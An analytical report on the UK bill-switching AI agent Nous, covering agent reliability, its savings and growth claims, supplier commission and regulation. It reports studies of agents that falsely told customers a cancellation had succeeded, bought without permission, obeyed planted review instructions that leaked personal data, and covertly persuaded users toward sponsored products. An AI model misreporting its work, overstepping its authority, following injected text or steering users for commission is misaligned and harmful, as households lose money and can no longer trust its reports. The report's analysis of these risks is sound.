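Agents sometimes fail partway through a job but report that they finished it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bookings and cancellations. Some of the simulated companies obstructed cancellation with discount offers, an option to pause and an exit survey. The agents failed to cancel in 440 attempts, and in 184 of those they told the customer they had succeeded. One very small model produced 108 of the false reports, while nine models cancelled successfully every time. A household that got a false report would keep paying for a service it thought had been cancelled.

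The customer's wording also affected the result. When the customer had ruled out offers in advance, no agent accepted one or paused the subscription. Without that instruction, four models did so in some of their attempts, and one did so every time. Nous could add the instruction to every cancellation, then wait for the company to confirm the cancellation before telling the household the job is done.

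Some AI agents buy things when they should ask first. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had fifteen people play the part of a shopper and mark how far an agent could go without asking, across 270 invented purchases. The researchers gave similar cases to 16 models, which often went ahead where people wanted to be asked first, even after recording that important product information was missing. The models' instructions said the customer didn't want unnecessary interruptions, which probably encouraged this. Still, the researchers cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone. Requiring approval for every new contract is safer than letting the model decide when to ask.

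### Text that misdirects an agent

Strangers can put instructions to an AI agent in the emails and web pages it reads. The agent's language model receives both the user's instructions and the document as text, and it can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction from the user. The planted instructions may be hidden from human readers or visible, for example in a product review.

Liu placed reviews addressed to AI assistants in some of the simulated shops. When a review asked for personal details, at least one of those details reached the seller in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review. Reviews promoting a particular option raised its bookings from 12% to 33%. The tests used open-weight models with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models. Microsoft has described a related failure in a network of agents,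 in which one malicious message led agents to disclose private data and pass the message on.

This risk is hard to avoid for a service that connects to a household's inbox, because anyone can send an email there. Liu tested a filter that removed reviews, promotional labels and optional form fields before the agent saw the page. The filter stopped the malicious reviews completely, but an agent that reads email can't discard the emails. Nous can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do after reading one. For instance, it could let the agent record a new price from an email but not send money or personal details to an address in that email.

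### Ten steps at 99%

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a broadband switch takes ten steps, from reading the bill to confirming that the new line works, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so about 96 of every 1,000 switches would go wrong. For 99% of switches to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

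*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) found something similar in practice. It tested agents on 291 shopping tasks, each with a budget and a set of coupons, and checked each result in seven ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the individual checks at rates from 69.8% to 99.7%, but passed all seven in only 50.2% of tasks. Multiplying the seven rates together gives 46%, which is close but slightly low because several failures sometimes fell on the same task.

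The calculation also assumes that nobody notices a failed step. If the agent notices the failure and retries once, with the same 99% chance of success, that step succeeds 99.99% of the time. A switch with ten such steps would succeed about 999 times in 1,000. Reliability therefore depends more on how many steps can fail unnoticed than on the total number of steps.

### What rules and staff can catch

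Suppose that failures in eight of the ten steps are visible, and that rules or staff fix them all. The other two steps, reading the contract's end date and the current speed, can produce a wrong answer that looks right.

| Checks in place | Correct switches per 1,000 | Wrong switches per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904 | 96 |
| Perfect checks on eight steps | 980 | 20 |
| The same, plus a second reading that catches nine in ten misread facts | 998 | 2 |

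The 20 remaining errors are difficult to catch. For example, the model might read the end date of the household's £46 broadband contract as 31 July instead of 31 January. A basic rule would accept 31 July because it is a valid date, so the program would wait for the wrong day and staff would see no exception to fix. The household would miss the £29 deal for six months and lose £102.

A better rule could catch this error. If the bill also gives a start date and a 24-month term, a program can add the term to the start date and stop when the result doesn't match the end date. When the document gives a fact only once, the best protection is a second reading by a person or a different model, because the same model may well repeat its mistake. Asking the customer to confirm the date also helps, though many people don't know when their contract ends.

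Even without AI, incorrect information sometimes leads energy companies to take over the wrong home's supply, which the industry calls an erroneous transfer. MoneyPlus Advice's *Erroneous transfers* puts the rate at around 1% of switches. According to Octopus Energy's *What is an Erroneous Transfer (ET)?*, they tend to happen when someone selects the wrong address or when the shared industry database contains an error. An agent might avoid address mistakes by copying the meter's reference number from a bill, but it has no obvious way to detect database errors.

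The experiments generally support dividing the work between models and rules. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that completed every booking correctly, while the best of the 17 models completed 82% correctly. However, the rule-based agent had a ready-made vocabulary linking customers' phrases to product features, and real letters don't come with one. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), 16 leading models ran purchasing for a simulated business. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and none of the three beat it in every run.

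### Does it work "basically every time"?

Marsh's standard is plausible for payments, where the best models already make few errors and a receipt check can stop the most common ones. It is also plausible for choosing energy and broadband deals, as long as a rule makes the choice from correct data. The evidence is much weaker for cancellations, tradespeople and anything that depends on a fact the model has read only once. His safeguard is a person who reviews and fixes exceptions, and that person won't catch a wrong switch that is never flagged as an exception.

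In conversation, "basically every time" could mean a success rate of 99% or 99.9%, but the difference matters with this many customers. If each of almost 250,000 households switched one service a year, about 2,500 would get a wrong result at 99%, compared with about 250 at 99.9%.

Nous could find out how reliable its agent is with modest effort by having staff compare a random sample of completed switches with the original documents and the customers' instructions. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, Nous could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 without finding a mistake, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

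## Do Nous's figures for users and savings add up?

Nous's figures for users and spending are consistent with each other. The claimed saving of £734 a year is plausible for a household that has neglected several bills, but it looks too high for an ordinary one. Nous supplied all the figures and has not published the data behind them. Butcher reports the monthly growth rate, and the other claims in the table come from Dina.

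| Claim | Figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Homes using Nous | Almost 250,000 | Just under 1% of UK households |
| Yearly spending managed per home | £2,765 | About £230 a month |
| Total spending managed | More than £685 million | £685 million ÷ £2,765 = about 248,000 homes |
| Saving per household | £734 | 27% of the spending managed |
| Growth since early 2025 | Around 25% a month | About 50,000 new homes in the latest month |
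| New households | One a minute | About 43,800 a month |

### How many homes does Nous manage?

Nous probably got the £685 million by multiplying the number of homes by £2,765, so the match in the table confirms little more than its arithmetic. It does suggest that the average covers every home counted, including those that had just joined.

Nous has not defined what managing a home's spending involves. On the free tier in April 2025, Nous showed members all their providers but managed only two services. Energy and car insurance together cost a typical household around £2,200 a year, so an average of £2,765 per home suggests that many homes have at least three services with Nous, or that the total includes bills it only tracks. Marsh told Dina that members are typically working mothers. Families use more energy and phones, so members may also have bigger bills than most people. None of the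 published figures counts completed switches, which would be a clearer measure of use.

The growth figures roughly agree. If the number of homes rose by 25% in a month to reach 250,000, it was 200,000 a month earlier and about 50,000 homes joined. One home a minute would be 60 × 24 × 365 ÷ 12 = 43,800 a month, or growth of about 21%. Rounding could explain the difference, because 50,000 a month is one home every 53 seconds. The twentyfold rise in workload that Marsh reported also fits, since it works out at 28% a month. Growth can't stay this fast for long, because at 25% a month Nous would reach every UK household in the summer of 2028.

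The starting point is more surprising. Growth of 25% a month for twenty months multiplies a number by 1.25^20, or about 87, so Nous would have had only about 2,900 homes in February 2025. Yet in its July 2023 press release, published by Ace Media, Nous mentioned "hundreds of thousands of users who have already signed up". If that meant 200,000 people, the number of homes it managed a year and a half later was less than 2% of that.

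Both figures can be true. Someone could have signed up for the free 2022 cost-of-living forecast, read it once and never returned, whereas a managed household should at least have given Nous some of its bills. The old sign-ups may also have helped the recent growth, because Nous could invite those people to try the agent and count each one who accepted as a new household. Alternatively, the 25% may measure something other than homes, such as activity or spending. Butcher reports it as growth in the service without specifying what Nous counted.

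### What does the £734 measure?

Dina attributes the £734 to a "typical" household, while Butcher calls it an average. The two can be very different. If nine out of ten households save £400 each and the other saves £3,740, the average is £734 but the typical household saves £400. The average would also be higher if Nous counted only members for whom it found a better deal.

Most members can't have saved £734 yet. With growth of 25% a month, about half of the homes joined in the last three months, and only about 7%, or some 17,000, had been members for a full year. The figure must be largely a projection. Nous may take the difference between the old and new price after each switch and scale it up to a full year. Or it may count the deals it proposes, including those that members ignore.

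Its earlier claims were also mostly estimates of what people could save:

| Date | Claim |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A typical household with children loses £1,000 a year |
| July 2023 | Nous can save households up to £1,000 a year or more |
| December 2024 | Nous can save a typical household more than £500 |
| January 2026 | A typical household could be overpaying by £781 |
| October 2026 | A typical household saves £734 |

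The 2022 figure comes from a company profile on ace.media. The January 2026 claim appeared in *How to save hundreds of pounds on your bills in January* (O'Neill, 2026), a paid feature on the parenting site Mumsnet. If both 2026 figures are right, Nous recovers 94% of what a typical household overpays. That would be remarkable for any switching service, especially one whose members have mostly just joined. More likely, both figures come from a similar estimate of the possible saving, and the wording changed from "could be overpaying" to "saves".

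Nous gave more detail about its method in December 2024, when the Irvine Times published Nous's list of eight ways to save a total of £2,827 a year. For broadband, Nous took the average out-of-contract price in its own data, £59.75 a month, and subtracted the price of a £24 deal to get a saving of £429 a year. For mobile, it compared an average out-of-contract bill of £31.79 with a £5 SIM-only plan, then doubled the saving for two phones to get £642. The rest of the list included giving up the gym and buying supermarket own-brand food.

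This method compares an average neglected bill with one of the cheapest deals available, so its result is close to the largest saving a household could make. A household in the middle of a contract can't save that much. Nous itself claimed savings of more than £500 for a typical household, far less than the £1,397 total of its own examples for mobile, broadband, energy and insurance.

The energy figure is doubtful for another reason. According to the list, most households could save at least £126, the same amount as in the July 2023 release, although energy prices had changed a lot in between.

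Any saving also depends on what the household would have done without Nous. Suppose Nous moves the household paying £46 a month for broadband to the £29 deal and reports a saving of £204 a year. If the household would otherwise have rung its provider a month later and got the price down to £32, Nous has saved it £17 in the first month and £3 in each of the other eleven, or £50 over the year.

### The loyalty penalty after 2022

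Much of the case for Nous depends on the loyalty penalty. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice estimated this penalty at £4 billion a year, which is about £140 per UK household. Customers who renew or switch regularly pay little or none of it, so those who never do pay much more than £140. But the rules have changed since 2018, especially in insurance.

Insurers used to offer new customers a low price and then raise it at each renewal, a practice called price walking. Citizens Advice had published its estimate in a formal complaint to the CMA about loyalty penalties in several markets. According to Oxera's *Which direction is the FCA walking on prices?*, the complaint helped lead the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurance sales, to investigate home and motor cover. Since 1 January 2022, insurers may not quote a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person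 as a new customer. They must also make it easy to stop automatic renewal.

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, by FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), compares prices from before and after the ban. The averages below cover 2019 to 2021 and 2022 to early 2024, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| | New customers, before | Existing customers, before | New customers, after | Existing customers, after |
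|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £177 | £272 | £222 | £272 |
| Motor | £458 | £437 | £569 | £460 |

In home insurance, the gap roughly halved, from £95 to £49. New customers paid more, while the average price for existing customers barely changed despite high inflation.

In motor insurance, existing customers already paid slightly less than new ones before the ban. But they are also safer to insure on average, partly because they have more driving experience, so insurers still made a bigger profit margin on them, and the margin grew the longer they stayed. After the ban, new customers paid £109 more than existing ones, which better reflects the difference in risk. Margins still rise somewhat the longer customers stay, but much less than before.

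The ban may not have caused these price changes, since the pandemic and inflation also affected prices. Chan and colleagues tried to isolate the ban's effect and found that it lowered the average motor premium by £6.63 but had no statistically significant effect on home premiums. They estimated the benefit to motorists at about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. These estimates come from the FCA's evaluation of its own policy.

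The ban reduces how much Nous can save people on car insurance. Another insurer may still be cheaper, and the FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* acknowledges that people can benefit from shopping around. But drivers no longer get a discount just for being new customers. In its December 2024 list, Nous claimed that "millions of people" overpaid for home and car insurance by £200 a year, a claim it attributed to official figures. That estimate most likely dates from before the ban.

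Broadband customers have no equivalent protection, and providers can charge them more once their contract has ended. According to thinkbroadband's *Ofcom says overall phone and broadband prices are falling*, 28% of customers are out of contract. For the other 72%, an agent can usually do little until the contract ends. In *Smoke, mirrors and megabits*, Citizens Advice urged Ofcom to end "hidden deals" and make it simpler to agree a new contract with the same provider. An agent that checked every year could help even customers who stay with their provider.

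### One household's possible saving

A household might have a default energy tariff, an out-of-contract broadband and landline package, two SIM-only mobile plans and one car. How much it could save on energy depends heavily on what its tariff is compared with. Default tariffs follow Ofgem's price cap, which limits unit rates and daily charges. According to Ofgem's *Energy price cap will fall by 7% from April* (2026), customers on fixed tariffs paid around £115 less than the cap on average in 2025.

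In late November 2026, the cheapest fixed deal listed in Uswitch's *Energy price cap* (2026) cost £1,754 a year for typical use, £31 more than the cap of £1,723 then in force. Ofgem's *Energy price cap to rise by 26% from January 2027* (2026) had announced a new cap of £2,166, which is £412 more than the same deal. A service could therefore truthfully report either a small loss or a large saving, depending on which cap it used.

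Advanced Television's *UK comms prices biggest drop in 2024* reports Ofcom data from September 2024 on broadband and landline packages. The standard prices that many out-of-contract customers pay were on average £7 a month higher than promotional prices, or £84 a year. The mobile and car insurance savings are assumed to be £5 a month on each phone and 10% on a £460 car policy, the average price existing motor customers paid after the ban.

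| Yearly saving | Against the cap in November 2026 | With the average energy saving in 2025 | Against the January 2027 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | £0 | £115 | £412 |
| Broadband and landline | £84 | £84 | £84 |
| Two mobile plans | £120 | £120 | £120 |
| Car insurance | £46 | £46 | £46 |
| **Total** | **£250** | **£365** | **£662** |

In the first column, the household stays on the default tariff for now. The middle column is the fairest test of Nous's claim, because the company published its £734 figure a month before Ofgem announced the January cap. It shows a saving of about half what Nous claims. The last column comes much closer, but it assumes that the cap stays at £2,166 for a year. A fixed deal also makes it harder to benefit if prices fall later. Media Drum World's *Energy cap rise explained* (2026) puts the usual exit fee at around £100 for gas and electricity together.

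A television package would add £120 to each total, because the gap between standard and promotional prices for those bundles was £17 a month instead of £7. Some households can certainly save £734. By Nous's 2024 figures, replacing one neglected broadband contract and one neglected phone contract would save £750. People with neglected bills are also more likely to sign up for a service like this, so Nous's members may save more than the average household.

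But for members to save £734 on average, they would need to make very large savings outside energy. If a household spends £1,723 of the £2,765 on energy and saves £115 of that, it has to save another £619 from the remaining £1,042, a cut of 59%. Someone moving from a £59.75 broadband deal to one at £24 could cut that bill by about that much, but such a large cut is unlikely to be the average across almost 250,000 homes.

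### Why people stay put

People often don't switch even when they know they could pay less. In 2018 and 2019, Ofgem (2019) ran five randomised trials of ways to encourage switching among energy customers who had been on a default tariff for at least three years. Customers told researchers that switching was a hassle, that they weren't sure how much they would save, and that they distrusted unfamiliar suppliers.

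Ofgem randomly assigned customers to a control group, which got no extra help, or to a group that received three letters over seven weeks. The first letter told them they were on one of the most expensive types of tariff. The second estimated how much they personally could save and named one exclusive deal, and the third reminded them of the deadline. Unless a customer opted out, their supplier sent their tariff and energy use to the switching service energyhelpline. To switch, the customer only had to ring or go online and give a name and postcode.

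| Trial | Planned size | Switched in control group | Switched after the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55,000 | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| Second | 105,000 | 3.5% | 24% |
| Third | 105,000 | 4.5% | 29.5% |
| Deal from a smaller supplier | 2,750 | 4% | 19% |
| Second attempt, six months later | 5,140 | 2% | 14% |

The first trial's figure is for letters from the customer's own supplier. When the letters came from Ofgem, 15% switched. In the later trials, Ofgem sent some customers similar letters that didn't name a deal, and 17.5% switched in the second trial and 24.5% in the third. Most of the increase therefore came from the rest of the package, which included the estimate, the reminders and the help with switching. Ofgem didn't test these elements separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

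Ofgem (2019) estimated that people who switched in the trials would save £13.2 million in total over the first year, with averages of £150 to £298 each depending on the trial. These figures were also projections, but Ofgem explained how it made them. They covered only people who switched, all from a group that had been overpaying for years.

Bad data can also distort such estimates. In the second trial, the supplier sent energyhelpline the wrong usage for about 19,000 homes with meters that charge less at night, so those customers would have received misleading savings figures. Ofgem excluded nearly 30% of the customers from its analysis, mostly for this reason.

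The trials are good evidence that practical help works, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other way. But even in the most successful trial, about 70% of customers did nothing after three letters with a personal estimate and a phone number. An agent that prepares the whole switch could persuade some of them, though Ofgem never tested a service that acts without a call or click from the customer.

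Automatic tracking also helps when a fixed tariff ends. A customer who does nothing goes back to a default tariff, and Ofgem didn't know whether people who had switched once would do so again. A second round of letters persuaded 14% of people who had ignored the first, which suggests that repeated prompts are worthwhile, and an agent can send one every time a contract ends.

Nous can't assume it has the same effect on its own members as Ofgem's trials had on customers. Its members chose to sign up, so more of them would probably have switched unaided than the 2% to 5% in Ofgem's control groups. The trial customers may also differ from Nous's members. Those who switched through energyhelpline tended to be older than average, and about 72% of them did so by phone.

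Nous could measure its effect in a similar way. For six months, it could send a random half of its new members only reminders, switch the other half as usual, and compare what the two groups pay. This would show how much Nous saves people beyond what they would have saved on their own, though it would delay some switches.

### The £1.7 trillion claim

Marsh told Dina that British homes make £1.7 trillion of automatic payments a year. That is roughly £59,000 for each of about 29 million households, which can't be right for ordinary household bills. Surveys by the Office for National Statistics put average household spending at a little over £600 a week in the year to March 2024, or roughly £32,000 a year. That covers nearly everything people buy, including food and holidays, which they mostly don't pay for automatically.

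Marsh may have used a total for something else. UK household consumption was roughly £1.7 trillion in 2024 in the national accounts, including an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay if they were tenants. Another possible source is Direct Debits, which total well over £1 trillion a year. But that total includes both business payments, such as tax, and people's credit card repayments, which count their shopping a second time. Neither total measures the household bills an agent could manage.

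The markets Nous works in are much smaller. Home and motor insurance premiums came to £22.4 billion in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. About 30 million households paying £1,723 a year for energy would spend £52 billion. If Nous managed £2,765 of spending for every UK household, the total would be about £80 billion, less than 5% of £1.7 trillion.

Marsh also predicted that agents would manage more than half of these payments within ten years. If his total is right, that would be more than £850 billion a year, over 1,200 times what Nous manages now. His forecast of the share could be right even if the total is wrong, but Nous's recent growth is little evidence for it. To reach half of all automatic payments, agents would have to handle rent, mortgages and council tax as well as the bills Nous covers today. An agent can pay council tax on time, but it can't save the household money by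 switching to another provider.

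## Who pays Nous, and could that bias its choices?

Households, employers and suppliers all pay Nous. The suppliers' payments could bias its agent if Nous keeps them and some suppliers pay more than others. Nous first promised to refuse these payments, then to pass them on to members, and by October 2026 was relying on them for part of its income. It is unclear whether members still get any of the money.

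### Changing promises on commission

In February 2022 Nous pledged never to take commission. It would offer its basic services free and charge only for the automatic service it was building. Marsh told Tech.eu that the offers in money apps such as Emma, Cleo and Snoop were "mostly a pretext to try to sell advertising or earn commissions". Later that year Nous repeated the promise in the Ace Media release about its cost-of-living forecast and added that it would not sell users' data.

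By July 2023 Nous was accepting commission and paying it to members as monthly rewards. In its Ace Media release that month, it claimed that this allowed a "strict commitment to neutrality", unlike comparison sites that depend on commission. The change was probably good for members. If a supplier charges the same price however a customer arrives, a household is better off when its agent passes on the commission than when the agent refuses it and leaves the money with the supplier. But members then had to trust Nous to pass on all of the commission.

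Nous restated the policy that November, when it earned B Corp certification, which is for businesses that meet certain social and environmental standards. According to Bdaily's *Household bills manager Nous achieves B Corp certification* (2023), the assessment covered customers, the community, employees, the environment and governance. The certification is some evidence of good intentions, but not an audit of individual switches.

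Marsh gave the clearest assurance in his November 2024 letter to Ofgem, where he wrote that Nous "does not profit from supplier commissions" and could therefore make independent decisions. A signed response to a regulator deserves more weight than an advert, but the wording would still allow Nous to receive commission if it passed the money on.

By April 2025, Nous's help page gave Premium subscriptions, paid for by individuals or their employers, as its source of income. Premium members earned cash rewards when Nous switched them. Free members could have Nous manage two services but earned no rewards, and Nous did not explain what happened to any commission from their switches. If it kept that money, the assurance to Ofgem no longer held for those members.

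In October 2026 Butcher reported that Nous had a free tier and paid subscriptions, and that payments from suppliers also contributed to its finances. He doesn't say who ends up with the supplier money, so we can't tell from his report how Nous now treats commission. Nous may now keep it, either on every switch or only on those of free members, or it may still give it to Premium members, which would help it sell subscriptions. Suppliers could also be paying for something other than switches. A household thinking of joining could check the membership terms.

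The current price is uncertain too. In October 2023, a MoneySavingExpert forum user put the subscription at around £50 to £100 a year. Ben, a staff benefits platform, later listed a price of £8.00 but marked it as an example, so it may be a placeholder.

### The cost of free members

A large free tier makes commission hard to turn down. If 5% of Nous's roughly 250,000 households paid £80 a year, Nous would receive £1 million, less than half the £2.36 million by which its net assets fell in 2023. If it also kept a £30 commission on one switch a year for each of the other 237,500 households, it would receive another £7.1 million. These inputs are invented, and the real split is not public.

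Employers are a safer source of income, because their fee doesn't depend on which tariff the agent picks. Startups Magazine reported that more than 70 companies were giving their staff membership through a scheme called Nous for Business. One was IAG Loyalty, which runs customer loyalty programmes and has more than 600 employees. In onboarding sessions, its staff found possible savings averaging £485 each, according to Employee Benefits' *IAG Loyalty financial wellbeing*.

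Employers probably don't pay for most of the households that Nous now counts. Even if 70 companies had 600 employees each and everyone joined, they would supply only 42,000 members, though the number of companies may have grown since.

### One household, two tariffs

Suppose a household pays £1,700 a year for energy and the agent finds two suitable tariffs. One costs £1,600, and its supplier pays the agent £10 for a new customer. The other costs £1,640, and its supplier pays £40. An agent that keeps its commission would earn £30 more by choosing the second tariff, which would cost the household £40 more a year.

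The table shows what each side gets in the first year. The household's gain is its saving plus any commission it receives, minus the agent's fee.

| How the agent earns money | Agent's income: cheaper tariff | Agent's income: dearer tariff | Household's gain: cheaper tariff | Household's gain: dearer tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of £60, no commission | £60 | £60 | £40 | £0 |
| Commission kept, no fee | £10 | £40 | £100 | £60 |
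| Commission returned, flat fee of £60 | £60 | £60 | £50 | £40 |
| A quarter of the saving, no commission | £25 | £15 | £75 | £45 |

Only the agent that keeps its commission earns more from the more expensive tariff. The household may never notice, because it still saves £60 and pays no fee. It is also better off than if it had paid an unbiased agent £60 to find the cheaper tariff. A subscription makes more sense when it covers several bills, because the household pays one fee and can save on each bill.

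A flat fee removes the agent's reason to prefer the more expensive tariff, but gives it little reason to search hard. The agent earns the same £60 however hard it searches, so it mainly has to do well enough to stop the member from cancelling. It might also favour suppliers whose systems create the least work for its staff.

Returning the commission also keeps the agent neutral, but it can change which deal is best for the household. The cheaper tariff's advantage shrinks from £40 to £10. If the more expensive tariff's supplier paid £60 instead of £40, the household would be £10 better off over one year with that tariff and its reward. On a two-year contract, the household would pay the extra £40 twice but get the reward only once, so the agent has to compare the total cost over the whole contract.

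The agent must also return all of the commission. If it kept half, it would still earn £15 more from the dearer tariff.

A share of the savings is the only arrangement in the table that pays the agent more for finding the cheaper tariff, but it also rewards the agent for exaggerating what the household saved. If the agent measured the saving against the January 2027 price cap instead of the November 2026 one, the same energy deal would appear to save £443 more, and a quarter share would add about £111 to the agent's fee.

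An agent that takes both a share of savings and a commission can still earn more from a dearer tariff. If it took a quarter of the saving plus the commission, it would earn £35 from the cheaper tariff and £55 from the dearer one. Its share would have to exceed 75% for the cheaper tariff to earn it more, because the cheaper tariff saves the customer £40 more but pays £30 less commission.

If Nous returns commission to Premium members but keeps the commission it earns on free members, it has a financial reason to favour a supplier only when choosing for free members.

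### Advertising, data sales and steering

Nous says it makes no money from advertising or selling customer data, and Tech.eu reports that it presents this as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. Under this policy, suppliers can't pay Nous for a prominent position, and Nous can't profit by passing a family's bank records to marketers. But in the tariff example, the agent could still earn £30 more in commission by choosing the worse deal, even though neither supplier bought adverts or data. Commission may be a stronger incentive than either, because the agent earns it only if the switch goes through.

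People are poor at noticing when a chatbot has a commercial motive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of the titles in a real ebook catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose a book from it. Some used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, and others talked to a chatbot.

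| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Persuasion had a much larger effect than position, and the labels made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot hid its motive, only 14.6% of readers reported noticing any bias. But choosing a book is mostly a matter of taste, and it is harder to talk someone into a worse energy tariff when both prices are visible. The researchers also told the chatbot to promote the books, and there is no sign that Nous gives its agent such instructions.

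Users can resist this sort of steering by asking for the facts in a form they can compare. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), tested what users could say to avoid this and found that a short request for a comparison table worked well. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models.

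A fixed rule that sorts energy tariffs by price can't be swayed by persuasion either. But neither the rule nor the table helps if the cheapest tariff never reaches the agent. An agent might leave out suppliers because they pay no commission, as some earlier switching services did.

### How earlier switching services earned their money

Weflip and Look After My Bills belonged to the price comparison site GoCompare. Ingrams reports in *Is energy auto-switching right for you?*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, that they could switch customers only to suppliers that had an agreement with their parent company or paid it commission. If the cheapest supplier had no such deal, the customer might never hear of it.

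Flipper charged customers £30 a year after their first switch and said it had no commercial relationship with any supplier. This allowed it to use tariffs that weren't on comparison sites. Switchd took both customer fees and supplier commission, much as Nous may be doing now. It charged £1.99 to £4.99 a month for its paid packages, and its free service switched people only to suppliers that paid it commission. Another service, Migrate, took commission and donated at least £10 of it to local causes.

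Free services seem to have attracted members more easily. Look After My Bills had around 200,000 members and Flipper had 30,000, although an appearance on the television programme Dragons' Den also helped Look After My Bills. If households generally prefer not to pay a visible fee, that would help explain why Nous kept its free tier after adding a subscription, and why it came to rely partly on suppliers for income.

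Which? tested three of these services, Look After My Bills, Switchcraft and Weflip, in December 2019 and published the results in March 2020. It asked each service for quotes for three households in different regions. The one in the North West used little energy, the South Wales one a medium amount and the one in eastern England a lot. It also collected quotes from the five biggest comparison sites and 12 of the biggest suppliers, and compared the recommendations with data on the whole available market.

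All three households were less likely to get the cheapest deal from an automatic service than from the comparison sites. At least 18 tariffs on the market were cheaper than anything the three services offered the medium user, and at least 22 were cheaper for the high user. The low user got the worst result, when one service missed 40 cheaper tariffs and recommended one that cost £216 a year more than the cheapest.

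These results don't prove that commission distorted the choices. Look After My Bills told Which? that it looked for "fair deals" from suppliers that treated customers well, and that these might not be the cheapest. But one of the services recommended a supplier with known customer service problems, which makes quality less likely as a general explanation. Comparison sites usually earn commission too, and they did better in the test. One difference is that their visitors see a list of deals and can choose the cheapest, while customers of an automatic service depend on the deal it selects.

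The test covered only three households at one point in time, and Which? ran a comparison service that competed with the companies it tested. The test also took place before Nous existed and before the energy crisis drove many suppliers out of business, so it can't show how well current services choose. Someone could use the same design today by giving Nous the bills of a few dozen different households and comparing its proposals with every tariff on the market that day.

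### The sceptics' case

Several users of the MoneySavingExpert forum doubted Nous's promises in the October 2023 thread *Nous co*. One predicted that Nous would move customers to whichever supplier paid the biggest commission, which "almost certainly won't be the best deal you can get". Another user replied that Nous gave the commission to its subscribers and promised that savings would at least cover the subscription. A third thought Nous would at best share the commission, because it couldn't stay in business if it gave it all away.

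Subscriptions were a reasonable answer to the third user's question at the time, but that answer is weaker now that suppliers pay Nous too. The savings promise was also modest, since a member who saved exactly the price of the subscription would gain nothing.

Other users argued that people could get the same result for free by switching through a comparison site, where they could see all the offers, and collecting cashback from a site such as Quidco. This argument is strong for someone who reliably does this. In the tariff example, that person would save £100 and might get cashback as well, while the agent that charges a fee and returns its commission would save them £50. But many people don't do it. In Ofgem's trials, fewer than 5% of long-standing default customers switched when they got no extra help.

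Nous did not reply in the thread. The closest it has come to a reply is the 2024 letter to Ofgem, in which Marsh argued that Nous could favour suppliers with "everyday low prices" and good service because it didn't rely on commission. Such suppliers would suit a household that wants to switch less often. But the argument depends on Nous not keeping commission, and its policy on that has since become unclear.

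### What would let a household check?

A notice that Nous "may receive commission" would not be enough. MoneySavingExpert (2015) told Ofgem that switching companies could easily hide commission information where customers would never click. It wanted companies to show their commission arrangements when a customer selects a supplier. MoneySavingExpert ran its own switching service, Cheap Energy Club, and may have expected the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself. Still, Nous could easily do the same by showing its commission when it asks a member to approve a deal.

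*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) makes a related argument, that conversational agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty and at a minimum disclose conflicts of interest. But disclosure has to include something to compare the deal with. A household that learns only that Nous will earn £40 from its new tariff can't tell whether the tariff is a bad choice. For each proposed switch, it would need to know:

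- the cheapest suitable deal on the market, and why Nous didn't choose it if it proposed another
- the commission on both deals, and how much of each Nous would keep
- which suppliers Nous left out of its search, and why

With this information, the household in the example would see both tariffs and could ask why Nous preferred the £1,640 one, which paid it £30 more, over the £1,600 one. There may be a good reason, such as poor service at the cheaper supplier. Until Nous provides these details, members can look up the proposed energy tariff on a comparison site before they approve it, or during the 14-day cooling-off period if the switch has already started.

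Members can't easily detect a small bias that affects only some switches, but Nous or an outside auditor could. *TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) describes a way to measure this kind of bias in AI travel agents. One model was told that the agency earned commission and wrote sales messages. A second model played a traveller who read either one of those messages or a plain description of the same trip. Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised the acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveller and by 3.5 points with another. Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller.

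Nous could run a simpler version on its own records. It would take a sample of past switches, set every commission to zero, run the selection again and count how many choices changed. An agent that had picked the £1,640 tariff for its commission would now pick the £1,600 one. The rerun would have to include suppliers that pay no commission, or it would miss any bias in which suppliers Nous searches.

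## What does UK law require of an agent that buys for a household?

Under UK law, a company is responsible for its AI agent's mistakes much as it is for an employee's. To recover money lost through a mistake on car insurance, a household should be able to use a free ombudsman, provided that Nous has the right status with the FCA. For mistakes on energy, broadband and mobile, it will usually have to go to court if it can't resolve the complaint with Nous.

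### What does "registered" mean?

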